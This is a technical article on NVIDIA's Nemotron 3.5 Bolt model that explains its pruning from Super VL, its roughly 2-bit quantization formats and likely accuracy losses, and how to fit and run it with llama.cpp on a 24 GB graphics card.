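No single cut produces 9 billion active parameters. Deleting experts or narrowing them leaves too many, and deleting layers leaves too few. Judging from these totals alone, NVIDIA seems to have combined several cuts and probably reduced the number of experts used per token.

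To make Bolt, NVIDIA kept all 88 of Super VL's layers but deleted some of the experts, narrowed the rest and cut the number used per token from 22 to 9. These changes lower the active parameter count from 12.1 billion to almost exactly 9 billion, and about nine tenths of that drop comes from using fewer experts per token. Roughly three quarters of the drop in total parameters comes from deleting experts, and the rest comes from narrowing those that remain.

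The 2-bit storage format probably explains why even the widest experts lost some channels. llama.cpp packs these 2-bit weights into blocks of 256, so the length of each matrix row must be a multiple of 256. The original width of 2,688 is ten and a half blocks, and Bolt's maximum of 2,560 is exactly ten.

### Which method NVIDIA used

Bolt and Puzzle-75B are so close in size that Bolt might appear to be the earlier model with vision added. The dimensions show otherwise:

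| | Super VL | Puzzle-75B | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Experts per layer | 512 | 512 | 240–496 |
| Channels per expert | 2,688 | 1,280–2,688 | 1,536–2,560 |
| Experts used per token | 22 | 4–18 | 9 |
| Mamba state size | 128 | 96 | 128 |

Puzzle-75B has as many experts as its parent but makes them narrower, while Bolt has fewer, wider experts. Puzzle-75B also has a smaller Mamba state than Bolt, a difference that suits the hardware each model was meant for. Bercovich and colleagues designed Puzzle-75B for servers that handle many requests at once, each with its own state. The smaller state made the Mamba part of the computation 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast with 8 to 512 simultaneous requests. On a laptop, Bolt usually serves one person, whose state takes up about 165 MiB, so cutting it by a quarter would save only about 40 MiB.

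NVIDIA's model card for Bolt, which Bartlett quotes, mentions an "architecture search" with a memory target of 24 GB. Puzzle is one such method, and its use would explain why the number and width of Bolt's experts vary from layer to layer. The 24 GB target makes sense only if the search used the weights' compressed size, since they would be far too large at 16 bits. NVIDIA therefore seems to have already planned on 2-bit storage when it chose Bolt's architecture.

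A second clue, a tag on Unsloth's download page for Bolt, points to a different method. The tag is for a 2026 paper called *Star Elastic*, by Ali Taghibakhshi, Ruisi Cai, Saurav Muralidharan and others. In elastic training, a large network and smaller networks within it share weights and train together, so one run produces several usable models. The tag shows some connection between the paper and Bolt, but not which part of the method NVIDIA used.

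The two clues are compatible, because Bercovich and colleagues used both methods in one project. They used Puzzle to find the shape of Puzzle-75B, then Star Elastic to train a smaller companion model that reads the prompt before Puzzle-75B writes the answer. Most likely, a search like Puzzle's set Bolt's dimensions, and elastic training played some part in scoring or retraining. This is an inference from the model's shape and the tag, and is too uncertain to base a reproduction of Bolt on.

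Both methods grew out of earlier work at NVIDIA. In 2024 its Minitron project pruned a model with 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion, then retrained the smaller models by distillation. NVIDIA then used Puzzle to make models with 51 billion and 49 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 70B. They ran 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy after at most 45 billion tokens of training. *Nemotron-H (2025)* extended the approach to a model that combined Mamba and attention layers, using a variant called MiniPuzzle to cut it from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion. The smaller model ran 20% faster with similar accuracy. Nemotron Elastic, the 2025 predecessor of Star Elastic, placed models with 9 billion and 6 billion parameters inside one with 12 billion.

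### What compression usually costs

Puzzle-75B gives the best indication of what a cut of this size does to different skills. Bercovich and colleagues compared it with Nemotron 3 Super at 16 bits, so the differences below come from pruning and retraining alone:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Puzzle-75B | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 82.1 | 81.1 | 99% |
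| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 83.8 | 82.4 | 98% |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 73.4 | 71.9 | 98% |
| MMLU-ProX (academic questions in many languages) | 79.5 | 77.5 | 97% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | 59.5 | 56.9 | 96% |
| Arena-Hard-V2 (open-ended requests) | 72.8 | 68.6 | 94% |
| Terminal Bench, hard subset (command-line tasks) | 25.5 | 24.0 | 94% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.5 | 16.5 | 89% |

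The model lost little on self-contained problems and more on open-ended requests and tasks with many steps. Its agent scores may be weaker because errors compound. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake in 61% of attempts, but at 98.5% it does so in only 47%. A loss that barely shows on single questions can therefore noticeably reduce an agent's success rate, although agents can also correct some of their mistakes.

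The score on Humanity's Last Exam drops by only two points, but this is the largest drop in proportion. The model plausibly loses obscure facts in pruning, because the sample text used for scoring rarely depends on them and the retraining covers only a small fraction of the original data. An agent that can search the web can make up for some of this loss.

Pruning also made the model's answers longer at first, but they returned to the parent's length during retraining. For someone running a model at home, longer answers take more time and use more of the context, so tokens per second can be misleading if a compressed model needs more tokens to do the same job.

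Cutting too much lowers a model's scores. For the companion model that reads prompts, Bercovich and colleagues reduced the average number of experts per token to about a fifth of the original and shortened the vectors that pass between layers by 7%. When they used this smaller model for the whole task, the average score over seven benchmarks fell from 79.9 to 72.8. Bolt was cut much less, with 41% as many experts per token as Super VL and vectors of the original length.

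These results are a reasonable first estimate of Bolt's text skills, not counting the effect of 2-bit storage. Bolt's active experts have about 35% of the parent's capacity on average, compared with 31% for Puzzle-75B. All of the tests used text, so they don't measure image or video skills.

### Why the context fell to 128K

Super VL has a context window of one million tokens, according to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026), and Bolt has one of 128K. Pruning doesn't in itself require a shorter window. Puzzle-75B scored 92.2 at a million tokens on RULER, which tests finding facts in long texts, against 93.9 for its parent. That project also aimed to serve more million-token requests on a single data-centre processor, and it raised the number from one to eight.

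Memory is the more likely reason. Bolt's attention layers need 1 GB to store 128K tokens, so they would need 8 GB for a million. Bartlett measured the weights at about 20 GB on the graphics card, so the total would be about 28 GB. Even if the stored tokens took up half as much space, the total would slightly exceed 24 GB.

That rules out a million tokens but doesn't explain why NVIDIA stopped at 128K. In Bartlett's test, the card had more than 1.8 GB to spare at that length, enough for 256K tokens of text. But NVIDIA wanted Bolt to share memory with other programs, and the vision encoder and draft model need room too. NVIDIA also trained Bolt on sequences of 128K tokens, whereas Puzzle-75B had further training at 512K. A user who raises the limit in llama.cpp can expect less reliable recall, even if the card has enough memory, because Bolt hasn't been trained at longer lengths since it was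 compressed.

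## How the weights were reduced to about two bits

Pruning left Bolt with 74 billion weights, which would take up 148 GB at 16 bits each. NVIDIA's file is 23.6 GB, an average of 2.55 bits per weight (23.6 × 8 / 74). Two bits can represent only four different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. NVIDIA keeps the weights usable by rounding them in groups and giving more bits to the parts of the network that need them most.

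### Rounding a block of weights

The simplest method divides the weights into blocks and stores one precise number, the scale, for each block. It then rounds every weight to the nearest of a few multiples of the scale. Two bits per weight allow four multiples, such as −3, −1, 1 and 3. Take a block of eight weights, written in thousandths:

7, −44, 9, −6, 8, 2, −10, 7

If the largest weight sets the scale, the four available values are −44, −14.7, 14.7 and 44. The method then stores −44 exactly but rounds the other seven weights coarsely, so 7 and 2 both become 14.7.

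Smaller blocks limit the damage from a large weight but need more scales. A 16-bit scale for every eight weights adds two bits per weight, which doubles the file size. A scale for every 256 weights adds only 0.06 bits per weight, but then one large weight affects 255 others.

Even the best format leaves a sizeable error at two bits. If the weights follow a bell curve, information theory gives a lower limit:

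average squared error ≥ average squared weight × 2^(−2b)

Here b is the number of bits per weight. At 2.06 bits the limit is 5.7%, so the typical error is about 24% of a typical weight. At 4.5 bits the limit is 0.2%, and the typical error is about 4%. A layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The output still has roughly the same relative error as the weights, and the rest of the network has to work despite that error.

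### How IQ2_XXS works

Iwan Kawrakow added the IQ2_XXS format to llama.cpp in January 2024, drawing on QuIP#, a compression method from Cornell University. IQ2_XXS rounds eight weights at once, using a table of 256 patterns in llama.cpp. Each pattern has eight magnitudes, and each magnitude is 8, 25 or 43. Most of the 6,561 possible combinations are missing from the table, so the converter has to pick a close match. An 8-bit index identifies the pattern.

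The format stores the signs separately. Eight signs would normally need eight bits, but IQ2_XXS uses seven. It requires each group of eight to have an even number of minus signs, so the last sign can be worked out from the other seven. If a group has an odd number, the converter flips the sign whose change causes the least error, usually that of a weight near zero.

Two scales turn the magnitudes into weights. Each run of 32 weights shares a 4-bit number s, from 0 to 15, and each block of 256 shares a 16-bit number d:

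weight = ± d × (s + 0.5) / 4 × magnitude

The eight weights above can be encoded by hand:

1. Seven of the weights are small and the second is large. Entry 3 of the table, counting from zero, is 8, 43, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, so the index is 3, or 00000011 in binary.
2. To turn 8 into 0.008 and 43 into 0.043, the two scales together must come to 0.001. If d is 0.0016, then s = 2 gives 0.0016 × 2.5 / 4 = 0.001. (In a real file, the other 24 weights that share s would also influence the choice.)
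3. Three weights are negative, which is an odd number, so the converter flips the sign of the smallest weight, 2. The second, fourth, sixth and seventh weights now have minus signs. The seven sign bits, in the order of the weights, are 0101011, and the eighth sign must be plus.

| Original weight | Four evenly spaced values | IQ2_XXS |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.7 | 8 |
| −44 | −44 | −43 |
| 9 | 14.7 | 8 |
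| −6 | −14.7 | −8 |
| 8 | 14.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 14.7 | −8 |
| −10 | −14.7 | −8 |
| 7 | 14.7 | 8 |

The squared errors total 451 with evenly spaced values and 112 with IQ2_XXS, and 100 of the 112 comes from the flipped sign. This group fits one of the patterns well, but many groups in a real model fit less closely.

A full block of 256 weights takes up 66 bytes:

| Content | Bits |
|---|---|
| 32 pattern indexes of 8 bits | 256 |
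| 32 sets of signs of 7 bits | 224 |
| 8 scales of 4 bits | 32 |
| 1 scale of 16 bits | 16 |
| Total | 528 |

Dividing 528 by 256 gives 2.0625 bits per weight.

Some models can't use the format because their rows don't divide evenly into these blocks. *IQ2 NL IQ3 NL Test Models* gives the example of Nemotron Nano 9B v2, an earlier NVIDIA model. Its row lengths are divisible by 32 but not by 256, so llama.cpp falls back to another format.

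The converter also has to decide which errors matter most. It minimizes a weighted sum:

Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the original weight, ŵᵢ is the rounded one, and hᵢ is the average square of the input that the weight multiplies. A developer measures these averages, known as an importance matrix, by running the model on sample text. This is harder for a mixture of experts, because the sample text may not reach every expert. For *Qwen3.6 35B A3B Pym Q2 MTP*, a compressed version of an Alibaba model, the developers used records of real coding-agent work and reached about 99.6% of the experts.

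### Why parts of the model differ in precision

NVIDIA stores most of the expert weights, and no other weights, in IQ2_XXS. According to Unsloth, it keeps the Mamba layers in NVFP4 and the output head (the matrix that scores each possible next token) in Q8_0.

NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell graphics processors. Its values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie, than at the ends of its range. Q8_0 is llama.cpp's basic 8-bit format. It stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127 times the block's scale, so the rounding error is at most about 0.4% of the largest weight in the block.

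| Format | Values before scaling | Main scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ2_XXS | ±8, ±25, ±43, in limited combinations | 4 bits for 32 weights | 2.0625 |
| NVFP4 | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 | 8 bits for 16 weights | 4.5 |
| Q8_0 | whole numbers from −127 to 127 | 16 bits for 32 weights | 8.5 |

Compressing the experts saves the most space because they hold about 66 billion of the 74 billion weights. At 2.0625 bits each, they take up 17.0 GB. The other 8 billion weights take up 6.6 GB, an average of 6.6 bits each. Cutting these weights to two bits would save only about 4.5 GB, and it would add errors to parts of the network that process every token. Errors in a Mamba layer also persist, because its state carries information from one token to the next. An error in the output head changes the token scores directly, and no later layer can correct it.

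*Mixture of Quantized Experts* (2023) also provides direct evidence that experts tolerate coarse rounding. Kim, Fahim and Awadalla of Microsoft stored only the experts of translation models at two bits and found that they withstood this much better than the equivalent layers of a conventional network. The Pym file has a similar design. It uses IQ2_XXS for two of the three matrices in each expert, a 3-bit format for the matrix that produces the expert's output, and Q8_0 for everything else.

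Bolt's Mamba layers have less precision than those of its smaller relative Lightning. NVIDIA (2026) stored Lightning's experts in NVFP4 but kept the large Mamba matrices in an 8-bit format. Keeping Bolt's large Mamba matrices in 8 bits would add about 2 GB, which is most of the memory that Bartlett found free on a 24 GB card with the full context loaded.

Storing the Mamba layers in NVFP4 also affects speed more than storing the experts in 2 bits does. For each token, the processor has to read all 4.4 billion Mamba weights, which take up 8.8 GB at 16 bits and about 2.5 GB in NVFP4. It reads only about 1.7 billion weights from the selected experts, or 0.44 GB in IQ2_XXS. Storing the experts in NVFP4 would raise that to just under 1 GB, so the main benefit of 2-bit experts is that they let the model fit in memory.

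### Training for two bits or rounding afterwards

A developer can produce low-precision weights in two ways. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model and uses sample text only to choose the scales and patterns. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) trains the model further while its weights are rounded, so that the weights can adjust to one another's errors. QAD works as follows:

1. The training software keeps a 16-bit copy of every weight.
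2. It rounds the copy to the low-precision format and runs the model on some text with the rounded weights.
3. It runs the original model, the teacher, on the same text at full precision and calculates the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.
4. It works out how each weight should change to reduce the divergence and applies the change to the 16-bit copy. For this calculation it ignores the rounding, because a rounded value stays the same under almost any small change and would give the software nothing to follow.
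5. It repeats the process on more text and finally saves the rounded weights.

The 16-bit copy lets small changes add up. Suppose a weight can round to 0.008 or 0.025, with the boundary halfway between them at 0.0165. A weight of 0.0160 rounds down. If each training step raises it by 0.0001, it passes the boundary after six steps and rounds up. Without the copy, the weight would return to 0.008 after every step. In IQ2_XXS, one such change can also change the pattern for the whole group of eight weights.

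QAD is especially convenient for a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. The teacher's probabilities reflect what the model learned during that training, so the developer doesn't have to set up the original tasks and rewards again.

Indirect evidence suggests that NVIDIA used QAD for Bolt. NVIDIA's phrase "native 2-bit quantization" implies that two bits were part of the model's design and not a later conversion. In its guidance to developers, NVIDIA says that post-training quantization covers most needs and recommends QAD for more aggressive compression. Two bits is much more aggressive than the four bits NVIDIA normally uses. NVIDIA's launch article for Super VL, Bolt's parent, also lists QAD among the methods used to make that model's 4-bit version. The IQ2_XXS format itself is not proof of further training, because llama.cpp's standard converter can produce it from any finished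 model with suitable dimensions.

At four bits, both methods work well. NVIDIA's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* reports that Nemotron 3 Nano was nearly as accurate after QAD as the 16-bit original. That version also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, which makes it harder to preserve accuracy. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA reports that the NVFP4 version matched 16-bit accuracy on nearly every benchmark. NVIDIA had already used NVFP4 during pretraining for Lightning and, according to *Nemotron 3 Super*, for Super, which gave these related models a head start.

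Lightning's model card gives scores at both precisions. The card describes post-training quantization with 1,000 samples of 32,000 tokens each, although according to NVIDIA's guidance to developers, the company also trained Lightning with QAD. The compressed file is 22 GB, a third of the original 66 GB.

| Test | 16-bit Lightning | NVFP4 Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 81.94 | 81.62 |
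| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.72 | 10.47 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 51.56 | 52.80 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same in several programming languages) | 39.33 | 36.47 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 24.58 | 23.46 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 71.88 | 72.88 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 52.00 | 49.19 |

The card lists 13 tests with percentage scores. The 4-bit version did worse on nine and better on four, and its average was about 0.8 points lower. It scored 2.8 points lower on long documents, one of the largest drops, but NVIDIA also stored the KV cache at eight bits, which may account for some of that drop.

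These results are weak evidence of how much a model loses at two bits. The minimum squared error is about 30 times as large at 2.06 bits as at 4.5, so a method that loses less than a point at four bits could lose far more at two. The best way to measure Bolt's loss is to compare the 2-bit file with the 16-bit version that NVIDIA's technical report lists.

### Measuring the loss with KL divergence

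KL divergence suits that comparison because it uses the probability of every possible next token, whereas a benchmark shows a change only when an answer switches between right and wrong. A developer runs two versions of a model on the same text and averages the divergence over all the tokens.

LocalAI's *apex moe quantization* gives measurements for a mixture-of-experts model that takes up about 64 GB at 16 bits:

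| Version | Size | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | about 64 GB | 6.537 | 0 |
| Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL, about 4 bits | 20.7 GB | 6.554 | 0.0097 |
| APEX Mini, a mixture of precisions | 12.2 GB | 7.088 | 0.0870 |
| IQ2_M, between 2 and 3 bits | 11.3 GB | 7.303 | 0.1113 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 7.3 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 7.3 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, which pretraining reduces. The loss is ln(7.303 / 6.537) = 0.111 higher for IQ2_M than for the original model.

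IQ2_M's divergence is more than ten times that of the 4-bit version. In the earlier distillation example, the student's divergence from its teacher was 0.085 before the training step. The 2-bit model's average divergence from its original was slightly higher. Yet it scored only 2.7 points and 1 point below the 4-bit version on LocalAI's two accuracy tests. Accuracy can fall this little because many changes in probability leave the most likely token the same.

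An average can also hide rare but serious errors. A model's predictions might match the original's on almost every token of ordinary prose but differ sharply at the one token that determines which file to delete. For an agent, it is therefore better to measure the divergence on records of agent work than on encyclopedia articles.

Unsloth publishes a chart of KL divergence against file size for Bolt, but gives no figures in the accompanying text. Unsloth may have measured the divergence from NVIDIA's 2-bit file. If so, the chart shows only the additional loss in Unsloth's smaller files, and a divergence near zero would not mean that a file is close to the 16-bit model.

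Unsloth calls its two smallest files "1-bit", but both average more than two bits per weight. UD-IQ1_S averages 2.24 bits (20.7 GB × 8 / 74 billion weights) and UD-IQ1_M averages 2.43. Unsloth reduced only some of the experts further and left the rest of the model unchanged. The IQ1_S format in llama.cpp uses 1.5625 bits per weight, half a bit less than IQ2_XXS. If Unsloth used IQ1_S, it would have had to convert about 38 billion weights, nearly 60% of those in the experts, to make its smallest file 2.4 GB smaller than its 2-bit file. The smallest file probably has the largest loss, particularly if Unsloth started from NVIDIA's rounded weights, because the new rounding errors would then add to the old ones.

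### The embedding table and the missing gigabyte

Unsloth says its 2-bit file, UD-IQ2_XXS, is an exact duplicate of NVIDIA's except that the embedding table, which converts each token into a vector, is stored in Q8_0 instead of 32-bit numbers. The listed file sizes, 23.6 GB and 23.1 GB, do not fit that description.

The table has about 131,072 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 537 million numbers in all:

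| Format of the table | Size | Saving from conversion to Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.15 GB | 1.58 GB |
| 16-bit | 1.07 GB | 0.50 GB |
| Q8_0 | 0.57 GB | none |

A 16-bit original would give a saving of 0.5 GB. With a 32-bit original, Unsloth's file should be about 22.1 GB, 1 GB smaller than the size Unsloth lists.

Bartlett's measurements support Unsloth's description instead. NVIDIA's file is about 22,548 MiB, and llama.cpp placed 20,447 MiB of weights on the graphics card, leaving about 2,100 MiB. llama.cpp normally keeps the embedding table in the computer's ordinary memory, and a 32-bit table would account for 2,048 MiB of the remainder. A 16-bit table would leave more than 1,000 MiB unexplained. NVIDIA's technical report gives a third figure, the table's size at Q8_0.

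Either Unsloth's file contains about a gigabyte that its description leaves out, or NVIDIA's file contains a 16-bit table and about a gigabyte of other data that stayed off the card. Running llama.cpp's gguf-dump tool, which prints the format and dimensions of every component, would quickly show which is true.

The discrepancy has little practical effect. Rounding the table to eight bits should hardly affect accuracy, because Q8_0's errors are so small. On a PC with a separate graphics card, a smaller table frees system memory but not the card's own memory, which is usually scarcer. On a laptop with unified memory, it frees memory that the processor and graphics chip share.

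### A large model at two bits or a smaller one at four

NVIDIA could instead have pruned Super VL further, to about 42 billion weights, and stored them in NVFP4 at 4.5 bits per weight. That model would also have taken up 23.6 GB. Whether Bolt was the better choice depends on whether the gain from its extra parameters outweighs the loss from coarser rounding.

The older evidence favours four bits per weight. In *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters. They found that, for a given total number of bits, four bits per weight almost always gave the best accuracy. Using three bits left room for more parameters, but these did not make up for the rounding errors. The study rounded finished models without retraining them and did not test two bits.

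A rough calculation helps explain their result. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated that the part of a model's loss that depends on its number of parameters, N, is about:

406 / N^0.34

The formula gives 0.099 for 42 billion parameters and 0.082 for 74 billion, so the larger model's loss should be about 0.017 lower. In LocalAI's measurements, the 4-bit version added 0.003 to the loss and IQ2_M added 0.111. Rounding to about two bits therefore raised the loss by roughly six times as much as the extra parameters would have lowered it. The formula describes conventional networks, not mixtures of experts, and LocalAI's model is only about half the size of Bolt. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a 2-bit model of this size needs a much better method than plain rounding to beat a smaller 4-bit one.

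Retraining can change the result. In *ParetoQ* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Meta trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to work at one, two, three and four bits, and at 1.58 bits, where every weight is −1, 0 or 1. For a given file size, the models at 1.58, two and three bits generally beat those at four. They also found a sharp change between three and two bits. At three bits and above, the retrained weights stayed close to the originals, but at two bits and below the models had to learn substantially different internal representations. These results are the best support for NVIDIA's choice of two bits, if NVIDIA did train Bolt to work at two bits.

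The result may not hold for a model like Bolt, which is much larger and inherits far more training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) analysed 465 pretraining runs and found that rounding a finished model does more damage the longer the model has trained. A plausible explanation is that a heavily trained network stores more information in each weight, so rounding loses more of it. Super VL's 26 trillion training tokens come to more than 200 per parameter, about ten times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for the best use of training compute. However, the models in Kumar's study had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the finding concerns rounding without retraining.

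Tests of recent models at very low precision have had mixed results. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, in the newsletter kaitchup, examined a version of Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with most weights reduced to −1, 0 or 1. The file shrank from about 800 GB to 94 GB, while the number of wrong answers rose by about 18%. A model that gets 80% of answers right would fall to about 76% with that increase. The figure is approximate because the tests used only 750 questions, 50 of them from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Very large models may tolerate coarse rounding particularly well, but not all do; the newsletter's headline calls a MiniMax model "bricked".

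The conversion method can matter as much as the number of bits. Maniac's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B 2bit* compares three files made from the same 35-billion-parameter model:

| File | Size | BFCL (function calls) | τ²-bench (customer service) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac, 2-bit | 11.8 GiB | 63.4% | 68.6% | 39% |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 11.45 GiB | 60.0% | 65.0% | 24% |
| Unsloth, 4-bit | 20.82 GiB | 67.0% | 65.1% | 30% |

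The two 2-bit files are almost the same size, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 15 points. Maniac's file uses IQ2_XXS for part of the model, as Bolt does. Maniac calls the 16-bit original the "teacher", which suggests that Maniac retrained the model by distillation. The file's lead over the 4-bit file on two of the three tests could come from that training or from chance. Maniac chose the tests and ran them on its own product, so the lead needs independent confirmation.

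Maniac and kaitchup both compared versions of a single model, so neither tested a large model at two bits against a smaller one at four in the same memory. Bartlett made that comparison with Bolt and a 35-billion-parameter model that runs on the same 24 GB card. The two models tied at classifying 47 short requests. With so few requests, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the task makes little use of a large model's extra knowledge. The tie rules out a severe loss of quality at two bits, but it doesn't show which model is better at harder work.

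A developer with 64 GB of memory could instead make a 4-bit version from the 16-bit Bolt. With the experts at 4.5 bits, the file would be about 44 GB and would avoid most of the rounding error. If NVIDIA's retraining has already recovered most of the accuracy, the larger file will improve results little and generate text somewhat more slowly, so it makes sense to compare the two versions on a sample of real tasks before switching.

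## Running the model on your own machine

To set up Bolt, you choose a model file, check that it fits in memory with everything else the model needs, install a program that can read the file, and test the model on text before images and video.

### Choosing a file

Unsloth estimates how much memory a computer needs for each of the four files:

| File | Size | Size in binary gigabytes (GiB) | Unsloth's minimum memory |
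|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 20.7 GB | 19.3 | 24 GB |
| UD-IQ1_M | 22.5 GB | 21.0 | 32 GB |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 23.1 GB | 21.5 | 32 GB |
| IQ2_XXS (NVIDIA's file) | 23.6 GB | 22.0 | 32 GB |

The estimates assume a short context and no images or video. Unsloth suggests 48 to 64 GB for more headroom.

Either of the two larger files is a good starting point, since their expert weights are the same. UD-IQ1_M is hard to recommend because it saves only 0.6 GB compared with UD-IQ2_XXS and adds rounding errors. UD-IQ1_S saves 2.4 GB, which can be worth the loss of precision on a 24 GB graphics card that must also hold the vision projector and the draft model.

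### Why NVIDIA says 24 GB and Unsloth says 32 GB

NVIDIA's figure is the memory the model uses, and Unsloth's is the memory the computer should have. The difference matters most on a machine with unified memory, where the operating system and other programs share memory with the model. NVIDIA's file leaves them about 2 GiB on a 24 GiB machine, which is too little, and about 10 GiB on a 32 GiB machine.

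A 24 GB Mac is a doubtful choice even for UD-IQ1_S, the smallest file. By default, macOS lets the graphics chip use at most about three quarters of unified memory, and UD-IQ1_S needs more than that even without any context.

The memory on a separate graphics card doesn't have to hold the operating system. Going by file sizes, a 24 GiB card can hold NVIDIA's file (22.0 GiB) and the draft model (0.8 GiB), with about 1.2 GiB left for the KV cache, the projector and working memory. In practice there is more room, because llama.cpp put only 20.0 GiB of the weights on Bartlett's RTX 3090.

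### How much memory the context needs

The KV cache grows with the number of tokens, T:

bytes = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number × T

Only Bolt's 8 attention layers store keys and values for each token. Each layer has 2 key-value heads of size 128, and llama.cpp normally stores each number in f16, a 16-bit (2-byte) format. The total is 2 (keys and values) × 8 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes per token.

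llama.cpp can also store the cache in Q8_0, which takes 8.5 bits per number:

| Context | f16 cache | Q8_0 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 4K (4,096 tokens) | 32 MiB | 17 MiB |
| 32K (32,768 tokens) | 256 MiB | 136 MiB |
| 128K (131,072 tokens) | 1,024 MiB | 544 MiB |

The results for 32K and 128K agree with the cache sizes that Bartlett measured.

An f16 cache is the better default for Bolt, although compressing the cache is common advice for a card with little spare memory. With 102,400 tokens already in the context, Bartlett's card generated 82.4 tokens per second with the f16 cache and 60.6 with Q8_0. He ran each of these long tests only once, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Q8_0 saves only 480 MiB at full length.

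### What fits on a 24 GB card

Bartlett measured only the language model. In the table below, the projector's size comes from NVIDIA's figure of 1.68 GB for the vision encoder and projector, which llama.cpp stores in one file. The working memory at 4K is an estimate.

| Use of memory (MiB) | 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the card | 20,447 | 20,447 | 20,447 |
| KV cache, f16 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 |
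| Mamba state | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Working memory | about 148 | 148 | 244 |
| Graphics driver and other overhead | 386 | 386 | 386 |
| **Total for text** | **21,178** | **21,402** | **22,266** |
| Vision encoder and projector | 1,602 | 1,602 | 1,602 |
| Draft model | 794 | 794 | 794 |
| **Total with both** | **23,574** | **23,798** | **24,662** |

The card has 24,576 MiB, of which llama.cpp could use 24,122. The full context fits for text, with 1,856 MiB to spare, but not together with both extra files. With a 32K context, everything seems to fit with about 320 MiB left, but the real margin is smaller because the vision encoder also needs working memory and Unsloth allows 1 to 2 GB for the draft model, which is more than its file size. A monitor plugged into the same card also uses some memory.

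On a 24 GB card, it makes sense to use the draft model for long text and leave it out for pictures, with a context of about 32K. Another option is to run the vision encoder on the CPU with llama.cpp's `--no-mmproj-offload` setting, which frees 1.6 GiB on the card but makes each picture slower to process. A 32 GB card has room for both the draft model and the vision encoder at full context.

Total memory use also depends on how many conversations the server prepares for. The change log of llama-cpp-ex, a package for using llama.cpp from the Elixir programming language, mentions a default of four slots, one for each simultaneous request. Each slot needs its own Mamba state, so four would take 659 MiB instead of 165 MiB. A single user can avoid this by adding `--parallel 1` to the command.

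### Installing a program that supports Bolt

The simplest choice is Unsloth Desktop, an app for Windows, macOS and Linux. A user searches for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in the app and picks a file. The app chooses the other settings and turns on the draft model by default.

llama.cpp gives more control, and its main version can now run Bolt, at least for text. Bartlett ran NVIDIA's file on version 0.7.0. By 9 November version 0.9.0 was out, as Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, noted.

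In its guide, Unsloth still directs llama.cpp users to a separate build, linked to proposed change 30520. The build's branch is called "iq1-narrow", so the change probably concerns Unsloth's two smallest files, which have IQ1 in their names. The change log of llama-cpp-ex covers llama.cpp up to version 0.7.0 and doesn't list change 30520, but it lists only some of the changes. Unsloth's download page shows a command for running UD-IQ1_M in standard llama.cpp, but this is weak evidence that the file works there, because Hugging Face generates such commands automatically.

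The main version is the right one for the two larger files. Unsloth's build is safer for the two smaller files, and for images or video if the main version rejects the projector. Unsloth gives instructions for building it on Linux with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its graphics cards.

A DGX Spark owner can also build llama.cpp from source. NVIDIA says to set the target architecture to 121, which matches the machine's GPU, and to allow 5 to 10 minutes.

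### Starting the server

Pictures require two files, the model and its projector, whose name contains "mmproj". The projector should come from the same download page as the model. This command starts a local server with both:

```
llama-server --model bolt.gguf --mmproj bolt-mmproj.gguf \
  --ctx-size 32768 --parallel 1 --port 8080
```

The file names are placeholders. If a model is split into several files, they should all be in one folder, and the command should include the name of the first file.

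Unsloth advises starting with a 4K context and raising it as memory allows. 4K is enough to check that the model loads but too little for real use, since a single long reasoning trace could overflow it. Raising the context to 32K adds only 224 MiB to the cache.

### Testing text, then an image, then a clip

Testing one type of input at a time makes a fault much easier to locate.

1. Ask a short question with a known answer, such as 17 × 23 (391). The reply should contain a clear answer and stop by itself.
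2. Paste in a long document and ask about a detail near the beginning. This tests the context setting and shows how much memory the card uses under load.
3. Send a picture that contains a few words of large text and ask Bolt to read them. Then ask the same question without the picture. If Bolt gives much the same answer, the picture probably isn't reaching it.
4. Send a clip of about ten seconds and ask what happens in it. llama.cpp needs two helper programs for video, ffmpeg and ffprobe. In its command-line tool for images and video, llama-mtmd-cli, the user types /video and the path to the clip, then the question on the next line.

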